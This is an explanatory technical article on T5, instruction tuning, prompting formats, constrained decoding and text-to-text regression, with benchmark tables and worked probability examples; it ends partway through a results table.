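# Text-to-text models and instruction tuning: T5, Flan, and their effect on zero-shot and chain-of-thought performance

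## Background: pre-trained language models and the ways of giving them a task

A text-to-text model is a language model that takes every task as text and returns every answer as text. It handles translation, sentiment classification, question answering and even the prediction of a number in the same way. The best-known example is T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer), which Google released in 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) presented T5 mainly as a common test bed for comparing training methods.

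Instruction tuning followed about two years later. It is further training on many datasets at once, with every example phrased as an instruction, so that the model can attempt tasks outside its training data. Google's instruction-tuning datasets are called Flan, and the T5 models that Google trained on the 2022 version are called Flan-T5. Most of the measurements in this literature date from 2018 to 2022. Current models score far higher, so the numbers are out of date as a record of what language models can do, but they are still useful evidence of what each ingredient contributed.

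### Tokens, attention and the Transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. T5's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 50,257. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind GPT-2's vocabulary as a compromise between characters and words, in which frequent words get their own tokens and rare words are split into several. Raffel and colleagues built T5's vocabulary from English, German, French and Romanian web pages, so T5 can process only a fixed set of languages.

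In the strict sense, a language model assigns a probability to a text by predicting each token from the ones before it. For a text of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

To write text, the model picks a next token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats.

Nearly all the models here are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A Transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which replaces every vector with a weighted average of vectors in the sequence:

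$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The model computes the weights afresh for each input. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is large when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ as the length of a key, the whole step is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

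where softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a sentence about a tuba that will not fit in a backpack because "it" is too large, attention lets the vector for "it" draw on the vector for "tuba".

A mask determines which positions in the sequence each position can use. With a fully visible mask, every position can use the whole sequence. A causal mask sets $w_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j > i$, so no position can use tokens that come after it. A model that learns to predict the next token needs the causal mask, because otherwise it could use the token it is supposed to predict.

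The original Transformer was an encoder-decoder, and T5 has the same layout. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) uses translation to explain this layout. An encoder turns the source sentence into an intermediate state, and a decoder turns that state into a sentence in the other language. The encoder has a fully visible mask, while the decoder has a causal mask and an extra attention step in each layer that attends to the encoder's output.

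Other models keep only half of the encoder-decoder Transformer. BERT, which Google published in 2018, is encoder-only. It reads the whole input in both directions, but it yields only one prediction per token or one per input, so it cannot write a translation or a summary. GPT-2 is decoder-only, with a single stack that uses a causal mask and processes the input and output as one continuous string. It can write any kind of text, but Raffel and colleagues point out that its vector for an early word of the input cannot take account of the words that follow, even though the whole input is available.

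### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the output layer

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model, BERT, in two stages that soon became standard. Pre-training uses unlabelled text, in BERT's case 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The main exercise was to pick 15% of the tokens, hide most of them, and have the model predict the originals. Fine-tuning then starts from the resulting parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and trains them further on labelled examples of one task. This second stage takes little computation, which Devlin and colleagues put at an hour or less on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors for any result in their paper.

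BERT outputs a set of vectors, however, which must be turned into an answer for each task. For classification, Devlin and colleagues took the final vector $C$ of a special marker at the front of the input and multiplied it by a new matrix $W$, which has one row for each possible label. The prediction is $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$. The matrix has three rows for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open the other, and two rows for a dataset of positive and negative film reviews. For SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of a Wikipedia passage, they instead added two vectors, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

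These output layers are small. For the smaller BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, the MNLI layer has 2,304 parameters, compared with 110 million in the rest of the model. But pre-training does not train these layers. The word "contradiction" never enters the model, and only labelled examples connect the second row of $W$ to that idea. One therefore cannot give such a model a new classification task just by describing it, because the task needs a new layer and data to train that layer.

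### Earlier attempts at a single format

Before T5, three projects tried to do away with the separate layers. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) recast ten tasks as question answering, with each example made up of a context, a question and an answer. For translation, the question is what the context would be in German; for sentiment, it is whether a review is positive or negative. The network produced its answer word by word, either copying each word from the context or the question or generating it from a vocabulary.

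Because the question now contained the labels as words, the network could cope with changes to them. When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry" after training, accuracy fell only a little. Their rules also required one model to handle all ten tasks. Training on all ten together lowered translation from 25.5 to 16.1 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, but raised the score for extracting unseen kinds of relation from 15.6 to 28.0. None of the ten tasks required a number on a scale as its answer, so the Decathlon did not show how a question-answering format would handle one.

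Radford and colleagues dropped the labelled data altogether. They trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text", according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). They reasoned that web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French phrase beside its English translation, and that a model which predicts such pages well must learn those tasks. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (too long, didn't read) after a news article and let the model continue.

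Adding the cue "TL;DR:" after an article raised GPT-2's average score on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, from 15.0 to 21.4. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. For translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 example pairs to show it the task, and it reached 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly below word-by-word substitution from a bilingual dictionary. A cue of this sort works only for tasks that people already mark in their writing, as they mark summaries with "TL;DR:". Web text has no similar marker for entailment.

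Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Unifying Question Answering, Text Classification, and Regression via Span Extraction*, used BERT with only one of its output layers, the one that marks the start and end of an answer in SQuAD. They wrote the possible labels into the input and had the model select the right one. For a dataset of sentence similarity, they approximated the numerical scores by listing the values 0.0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 5.0. The average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was 82.3, against 82.0 for BERT with separate output layers, which is best read as a tie. The method requires the answer to be present in the input, and as Raffel and colleagues observe, no one can list every possible translation or summary in advance.

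Later formats had the same problem. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) note in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that methods which put every dataset into one fixed prompt usually fail on tasks the prompt cannot express. T5 avoided this by allowing free text as both input and output.

### One question, several prompts

GPT-2's cue is an early example of a prompt, the text a user gives a trained model to get an answer. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains the question or instruction without solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples first. Either kind can also call for a chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer.

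The table shows the same question in each form. The question is slightly reworded from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The right-hand column gives the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their few-shot prompts contained eight solved examples, but the table shows only one.

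| Prompt | What the model reads | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. How many are there now? | 10.4% |
| Few-shot | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he? Answer: 11. Then the cafeteria question. | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | The cafeteria question, then "Let's think step by step." | 40.7% |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | The tennis question, with its working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11) before the answer. Then the cafeteria question. | 48.7% |

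In an example from Wei and colleagues, the model answers 27 when given a plain few-shot prompt. When the prompt also shows the working, the model gives the correct answer, 9.

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, mainly for programs, as a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the prompt, with no further training, raised the accuracy of very large models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The gain seems to have come from writing the steps in words before the answer. In their tests, accuracy stayed near the baseline when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it the same room for computation, and when the reasoning came after the answer. Writing only an equation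 helped with problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K.

Kojima and colleagues showed that the single phrase "Let's think step by step" produced most of the gain without the examples. The model first writes its reasoning after the phrase, then receives the question and that reasoning again, followed by a second cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Accuracy depended a good deal on the wording. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, the full phrase gave 78.7% and "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while a remark about a nice restaurant gave 17.5%, about the same as no phrase. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the full phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

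But text-davinci-002 had already been trained to follow instructions, so its zero-shot scores are not those of a plain pre-trained model. Kojima and colleagues got a similar jump on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%, with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model without that training. The phrase therefore works without instruction tuning, but its effect does seem to depend on model size. Wei and colleagues saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters, while the largest T5 has 11 billion. They found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

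### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in the work on T5 and Flan.

| Benchmark | What it asks | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Short classification tasks: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, whether one implies another | Average over tasks, mostly of accuracy; some tasks use F1 or a correlation |
| SuperGLUE | A later set in the same style, with passage questions, cause and effect, word senses and ambiguous pronouns | Average over tasks |
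| MMLU | Four-option questions on knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects | Accuracy; guessing gives about 25% |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 tasks on which an earlier large model scored below human raters, taken from BIG-bench, a community-built collection of difficult tasks | Share of answers that match the expected one, averaged over tasks |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems that take several steps | Share of correct final numbers |

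A small difference in the SuperGLUE average may come from a few examples in one task, CB, which has only 56 validation examples. When Raffel and colleagues trained the same model ten times, its F1 score on CB had a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

Scoring rules also differ from paper to paper. For multiple-choice questions, Sanh and colleagues choose the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the answer is always valid. Kojima and colleagues let the model write freely and take the first capital letter in its final answer. For arithmetic, they take the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. Neither method scores the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct answer that it reached through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found that two were correct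 by coincidence.

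## How one model handles every task as text in and text out

T5 receives one string and returns another. To add a task, a programmer chooses how to write each example as an input string and its correct answer as a target string, and nothing inside the model changes. Raffel and colleagues begin each input with a short prefix that identifies the task. The table shows five of their conversions.

| Task | Input string | Target string |
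|---|---|---|
| Translation | translate English to German: That is good. | Das ist gut. |
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | cola sentence: John made Bill master of himself. | acceptable |
| MNLI: does the premise imply the hypothesis? | mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. | entailment |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | stsb sentence1: … sentence2: … | 2.6 |
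| WSC: what does the pronoun refer to? | wsc: The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because \*they\* feared violence. | The city councilmen |

The translation prefix reads like an instruction, but "cola" and "stsb" are dataset names that don't describe the task. The model learns during fine-tuning what kind of output to produce for each prefix. Raffel and colleagues found that the exact wording of a prefix had little effect, as one would expect of an arbitrary label, though they did not try many alternatives. Templates that describe the task in plain language came later, with instruction tuning.

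The target words are also partly arbitrary. MNLI stores its labels as numbers, and the conversion replaces 2 with "contradiction". In RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, the negative label becomes "not_entailment". For COPA, which asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event, the target in the published example is "True".

### Training and decoding

Training raises the probability of the target string given the input string. For an input $x$ and a target made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

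$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target, so this is maximum-likelihood training. Suppose, for simplicity, that "Das ist gut" is three tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole string then has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is 1.02.

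In teacher forcing, each term in the sum depends on the earlier tokens of the correct answer, whatever the model would have written. If the model gives "Es" the highest probability as the first word, the loss for the first position goes up, but the decoder still receives "Das" when it predicts the second token. Because the whole target is available in advance, the decoder can process all its positions at once, with the causal mask hiding later tokens from each position.

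At test time the decoder has no correct answer to read, so it continues from its own output. Raffel and colleagues use greedy decoding in most of their experiments, which means the model takes the most probable next token at each step until it produces an end marker. This does not always find the most probable string. For example, greedy decoding chooses a first token with a probability of 0.6 over one with a probability of 0.4. If the best continuation of the first has a probability of 0.5 and that of the second 0.9, the chosen string has a probability of 0.30, while the other would have had 0.36.

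T5 handles MNLI the same way as translation, with a label such as "entailment" as the target text. It produces this word with the same output layer it used in pre-training, when it learned to fill in missing stretches of text (span corruption). That layer scores every token in the vocabulary, so T5 doesn't need a new, untrained output layer as BERT did.

Removing the special layer does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Raffel and colleagues' baseline T5 scored 84.2% on MNLI and 80.9% on SQuAD, against 84.4% and 80.8% for the smaller BERT model. The comparison is imperfect because this T5 has about twice as many parameters and trained on about a quarter as much text.

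### Similarity scores and ambiguous pronouns

STS-B was the one task that Raffel and colleagues could not convert directly to text, because its answers are numbers on a scale, which they give as 1 to 5. Most of the scores were multiples of 0.2, so they rounded every score to the nearest multiple and wrote it as a string. For example, 2.57 becomes "2.6". This turns the regression problem into classification with 21 classes. At test time, they converted any output that spelled a number between 1 and 5 back to a number and counted any other output as wrong. The baseline model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores.

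Pronoun tasks needed a bigger change. An example in WSC, the Winograd task in SuperGLUE, consists of a passage, a pronoun, a candidate noun phrase, and a label that is true if the pronoun refers to the candidate. Raffel and colleagues put asterisks around the pronoun and trained T5 to write the noun phrase it refers to. But a "false" example doesn't identify the right noun phrase, so they dropped about half of the WSC training set. They made up for this with about 1,000 examples from another pronoun dataset.

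WSC is still scored on true-or-false answers, so Raffel and colleagues convert the model's output back. They count the output as "true" if all its words appear in the candidate phrase, or if all the candidate phrase's words appear in the output. By that rule, "councilmen" matches "The city councilmen".

### Reading a label off the output

For ordinary classification, Raffel and colleagues compare the generated text with the correct label. If T5 writes "hamburger" when the labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", the answer is wrong. They never saw a trained model do this, but their models had trained on many examples of each task and had learned its label words. A model that has not trained on a task may well answer "Yes, it does" when the correct label is "entailment".

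Rank classification avoids this by scoring only the permitted answers. Given a set of options $C$, where option $c$ consists of tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the prediction is

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_t \log p_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Sanh and colleagues use this method for multiple-choice questions. They do not adjust for length, which puts long options at a disadvantage. For example, an option of two tokens with a probability of 0.6 each scores 0.36 and ranks below a single-token option at 0.40.

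A more serious problem is that the model may spread its probability over several wordings of one answer, as Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, point out. Take these invented numbers for a question whose correct answer is yes:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.30 |
| Other ways of saying yes ("correct", "it does", "true") | 0.20 |
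| "no" | 0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.15 |

The model assigns a total probability of 0.50 to affirmative answers and 0.35 to "no". Rank classification compares only 0.30 with 0.35 and returns "no". Greedy decoding would fail here too if each answer starts with a different token.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues dealt with this by changing the input. They instruction-tuned a decoder-only model on 62 datasets to produce FLAN, and ended each classification input with the word OPTIONS and a list of the possible answers. Because the list shows the expected wording, a model trained on this pattern can move the 0.20 probability from "correct" and "it does" to "yes". The suffix makes a valid answer more likely but does not guarantee one, and someone must know the options in advance.

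### What the format gains and what it costs

The main benefit is that every task uses the same model, loss and decoding procedure, with no task-specific layers. Raffel and colleagues could therefore change one factor, such as the pre-training data, and measure the effect on translation, summarization and classification.

One drawback is that T5 doesn't directly give class probabilities, because it assigns a probability to every possible string, not just to the labels. The probabilities of the permitted labels can be rescaled to add up to 1, but the wording problem remains. In the example above, rescaling gives 0.46 for "yes" and 0.54 for "no". Counting the other affirmative answers as "yes" would raise its share to 0.59.

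The format also allows invalid outputs, treats numbers as text rather than quantities, and uses a decoder that can generate any text even when the answer is one word. Researchers and companies worked on all of these problems in 2025 and 2026.

### Predicting numbers as text

*RELISH* (2026) explains the weakness of T5's approach to numbers. If the right answer is 1.0, then 0.9 (squared error 0.01) is a much better prediction than 0.1 (squared error 0.81). But the usual loss compares tokens and ignores how close two numbers are. A model can still learn that 0.9 and 1.0 are close, but only from the data, where similar inputs tend to have similar scores.

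Much of the recent work keeps numbers as text but changes how the model reads and writes them. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for predicting numbers as decoded strings. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to write the input as a string, train on the target number's tokens with the ordinary loss, and combine several samples into one prediction at test time.

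Greedy decoding can return a number far from where the model puts most of its probability, and combining samples fixes this. Suppose a model gives "1.0" a probability of 0.4, "4.8" a probability of 0.3 and "5.0" a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding will probably return 1.0, although the values near 5 have a combined probability of 0.6. The median is 4.8, and the mean is 3.34, which minimizes the expected squared error. The spread of the samples also indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

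*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) applies the text-to-text approach to predicting numerical properties of computer programs. Its model uses an encoder from T5Gemma, a newer encoder-decoder from Google, and writes numbers in a kind of scientific notation. For 72.5, the decoder writes a plus sign, then a minus sign and a 1 for the exponent, then the digits 7, 2 and 5, which together mean $+10^{-1} \times 725$. Raffel and colleagues fixed the range of answers in advance for STS-B, but this format makes that unnecessary. At each step the decoder can choose only tokens that continue a valid number, so its answer is always a number.

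*RELISH* argues that sampling only partly solves the problem, because the model still assigns probabilities to written numbers such as "3.5" rather than to points on a continuous scale. It proposes a separate output component for regression, which gives up some of the uniformity that made T5's format attractive.

### Constraining the output

The restriction to valid numbers is an example of constrained decoding. At each step, software blocks every token that can't lead to a valid output. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how Outlines, a widely used tool, turns a format specification into a finite state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state has its own list of permitted tokens.

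Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking step as a formula. Let $V_t$ be the set of tokens permitted at step $t$. The constrained probability of a token $s_t$ in this set is

$$p_C(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) = \frac{p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens before masking. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Because $Z_t$ is at most 1, masking can only raise the probability of a correct answer that fits the format. From this Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constraints do no harm when the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same.

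This result concerns the chance of sampling the right answer. In the yes/no example, masking everything except "yes" and "no" raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.46, as the formula implies. But "no" rises to 0.54, so greedy decoding still gives the wrong answer. Constrained decoding guarantees a valid label but does not recover the probability the model gave to other wordings.

In practice, the gains are mostly modest. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model reasons freely to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then extracts the answer. Forcing that answer to be exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points across six Qwen models, with the prompt and reasoning unchanged. The largest gain from such a rule in any of their tests was 17.4%. Rules that only enforced the format, without limiting the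 possible answers, helped less consistently.

Earlier studies had found that structured formats harm reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also saw such harm, but they attribute it mainly to the prompts and formats rather than the masking. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 77% on the four-name task when it reasoned inside a JSON record (a common format for structured data), compared with 90% when it reasoned freely and only its answer was constrained. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better when it reasoned inside JSON, averaging 78% compared with 72%.

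*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) attributes more of the harm to the constraint itself. When $Z_t$ is small, the model has to continue with text to which it gave a low probability, and the distortion builds up from token to token. The paper proposes letting the model write a free draft and then produce the constrained answer with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion. Some of that gain probably comes from the room the draft gives the model to reason. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the no-harm proof assumes that the reasoning is already fixed. Both sets of results favour free reasoning followed by a constrained answer, at least for most of the models tested.

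Constraining a model's output can also hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, concludes that constraints help when they remove formatting mistakes without interfering with how the model finds an answer, and hurt when they turn visible failures into valid but wrong answers. A program can detect an invalid label such as "hamburger" and ask the model again, but it can't detect when a valid label such as "neutral" is wrong.

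### Probabilities without generated text

A newer kind of system answers a fixed set of questions without generating text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) lists the drawbacks of classifying with generated text: someone has to extract the answer from the output, its probability is usually missing or unreliable, and every generated token costs money. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, instead returns a probability for each option. OpenAI made a similar service generally available in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it is up to ten times faster than generating text with the same underlying model, GPT-6 Luna.

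Jev is closed, but *Our Own Jev* (2026) shows how to build something similar from an ordinary decoder-only model. Each option gets a letter. The model processes the question once, and the software reads the scores at the position where the answer letter would come next. If $z_c$ is the score of the letter for option $c$, the probability of that option is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

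This is rank classification with the options listed in the input, much as in FLAN. Because each letter is a single token, long options are at no disadvantage, and the model is unlikely to spread its probability over different wordings. This gives class probabilities like BERT's, but from the model's existing output layer. *Our Own Jev* trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to adjust the model while its original parameters stay fixed.

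### Comparison with small classifiers

Small models fine-tuned for one task remain competitive when there are many labelled examples. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoder-only models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores below are macro-F1, an average that counts each class equally.

| Dataset | Labels | Training examples | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best prompted model |
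|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (short review phrases) | 2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (types of entity) | 14 | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

On AG News, a million requests cost $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted model. Neither prompted model is current, so the accuracy gaps may be different now, and cheaper services such as Jev have changed the price comparison.

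Results with newer models vary. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of anxiety detection in social media posts, the best fine-tuned encoder scored 0.831. Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher, at 0.846, and GPT-5.6-luna lower, at 0.806. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 clearly beat BERT, with an F1 score of 77.3 against 57.7 on one dataset and an accuracy of 91.9% against 85.3% on another. But the BERT figures come from 2018, and a better-tuned encoder might narrow the gap.

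Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran the broadest test in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*. They took 24 recent research papers and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, keeping the original test data and scoring rules. Without any labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 test sets where the original method had not trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the other 38. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so the overall rate would probably be higher on a random sample.

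They attribute about half of the shortfalls to labels that cover more than their names suggest. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and chose it for 85 posts, while the annotators had chosen it for 150. This is a limit of describing labels in words. T5 trained on examples of each task, so it could learn any convention behind a target string.

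Šuppa and Kopčan compared three remedies on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short of the original method, using 500 training labels and a validation set. Rewriting Jev's questions and calibrating its answers closed a median of 72% of the gap, fine-tuning a small encoder closed 59%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, closed 97%. The Qwen fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter that took about an hour to train on one GPU.

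## How T5 was pre-trained, and whether its encoder-decoder design matters

T5 gets much of its accuracy on labelled tasks from pre-training. When Raffel and colleagues skipped it and trained the same network directly on the tasks, the GLUE average fell from 83.28 to 66.22 and the SuperGLUE average from 71.36 to 53.04. English-to-French translation barely changed (39.77 BLEU instead of 39.82), because that dataset is so large that pre-training adds little.

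### Span corruption

T5's pre-training task removes short stretches of a text and has the model write them out. Raffel and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Suppose a program removes "for", "inviting" and "last". It fills each gap with a marker called a sentinel, an extra vocabulary token that corresponds to no piece of text. "For" and "inviting" are next to each other, so they share one sentinel. With the sentinels written as X, Y and Z, the training example is:

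| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| Thank you X me to your party Y week. | X for inviting Y last Z |

The Z marks the end of the target. This is an ordinary text-to-text example, so pre-training uses the same loss as fine-tuning.

Now take a text of 500 tokens. The program removes 15% of them, or 75 tokens, in 25 spans with an average length of 3. Each span leaves one sentinel in the input and puts one in the target, which also has the closing sentinel:

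$$\text{input} = 500 - 75 + 25 = 450, \qquad \text{target} = 75 + 25 + 1 = 101.$$

The short target reduces the compute needed for training, since the decoder generates 101 tokens instead of 500. Raffel and colleagues tried several other tasks on the same 220-million-parameter model.

| Pre-training task | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled tokens back in order | 73.17 | 58.47 |
| Read the first part of a text and write the rest | 80.69 | 65.27 |
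| Rewrite a whole text in which 15% of tokens are masked or swapped, as in BERT | 82.96 | 69.85 |
| Write only the missing tokens, chosen one by one | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| Write only the missing tokens, chosen in spans of about 3 | 83.49 | 72.53 |

Scores from ten runs of the baseline (the fourth row) had a standard deviation of 0.24 on GLUE and 0.42 on SuperGLUE, so the last three tasks are nearly tied on GLUE. Varying the removal rate between 10% and 25% made little difference. Raffel and colleagues concluded that the choice among gap-filling tasks should depend mainly on how much computation each requires.

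### The C4 corpus

T5's pre-training text came from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Raffel and colleagues made from the April 2019 pages of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They kept only lines that end in punctuation and removed repeated passages. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with any word on a list of obscenities, and pages that a language detector did not rate as almost certainly English. They also dropped every page with a curly bracket, to get rid of computer code. This left about 750 GB of text.

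The filtering helped. A model pre-trained on the 6.1 TB of unfiltered pages did worse on every benchmark than one pre-trained on C4, and scored 68.04 on SuperGLUE. But Wikipedia plus a collection of books beat C4 on SuperGLUE, scoring 73.24 with only 20 GB of text. Nearly all of that gain came from MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction.

A large corpus helps because a long training run doesn't have to repeat it. Repeating half a billion tokens 64 times did little harm, but repeating 8 million tokens 4,096 times lowered the SuperGLUE score to 59.29.

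### The 2019 architecture comparison

Raffel and colleagues compared the encoder-decoder with two single-stack models. One was a decoder-only language model with a causal mask. The other, a prefix model, was the same network with a mask that lets every input position attend to the whole input and applies causal masking only to the output.

A fair comparison is hard to set up. Suppose a stack of $L$ layers has $P$ parameters, and a task has $n$ input tokens and $m$ output tokens. A decoder-only model runs all its layers on all the tokens, which takes about $L(n+m)$ layer steps. An encoder-decoder with $L$ layers in each half runs the encoder on the input and the decoder on the output:

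$$Ln + Lm = L(n+m).$$

It does the same amount of computation but has $2P$ parameters. A decoder-only model with $2L$ layers would match its parameters but take twice the computation. So one can match parameters or computation, but not both. (This ignores the decoder's extra attention to the encoder, which holds about 10% of the parameters.)

In the table, $M$ is the computation the full encoder-decoder needs for one example. "Denoising" is the gap-filling task. "LM" is ordinary language modelling, in which the encoder-decoder and the prefix model are given the start of a text and predict the rest.

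| Architecture | Pre-training | Parameters | Computation | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Denoising | $2P$ | $M$ | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| Encoder-decoder, shared parameters | Denoising | $P$ | $M$ | 82.81 | 70.73 |
| Encoder-decoder, half the layers | Denoising | $P$ | $M/2$ | 80.88 | 68.42 |
| Prefix model | Denoising | $P$ | $M$ | 81.82 | 68.11 |
| Decoder-only | Denoising | $P$ | $M$ | 74.70 | 55.02 |
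| Encoder-decoder | LM | $2P$ | $M$ | 79.56 | 64.29 |
| Prefix model | LM | $P$ | $M$ | 79.68 | 64.86 |
| Decoder-only | LM | $P$ | $M$ | 73.78 | 56.51 |

T5's design beat the standard decoder-only recipe by 9.5 points on GLUE and 14.9 on SuperGLUE, but the two models differ in both architecture and pre-training task. Giving the decoder-only model the prefix mask closes more than half of the gap, raising its GLUE score from 73.78 to 79.68. When both were pre-trained on language modelling, the encoder-decoder did no better than the prefix model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the model use the whole input at every position, and much of the rest from denoising.

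The shared-parameter variant uses one set of weights for both the encoder and the decoder. It can be compared directly with the prefix model because the two have the same parameter count and use the same amount of computation. The shared variant scored 1.0 point higher on GLUE and 2.6 points higher on SuperGLUE, which Raffel and colleagues attribute to the decoder's separate attention to the encoder. It scored only about half a point below the full encoder-decoder, so the second set of parameters explains little of T5's lead.

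All these models had 220 million parameters or fewer, and Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned them on every task they were tested on, so the comparison does not show which design works best when a model is prompted to do an unfamiliar task.

### Results by size

For the final T5 models, Raffel and colleagues switched to span corruption and pre-trained on about 1 trillion tokens instead of 34 billion. They also mixed some labelled tasks into pre-training and fine-tuned separately on each GLUE and SuperGLUE task. For translation and summarization, they used beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs at each step.

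| Model | Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 | 79.1 | 26.7 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
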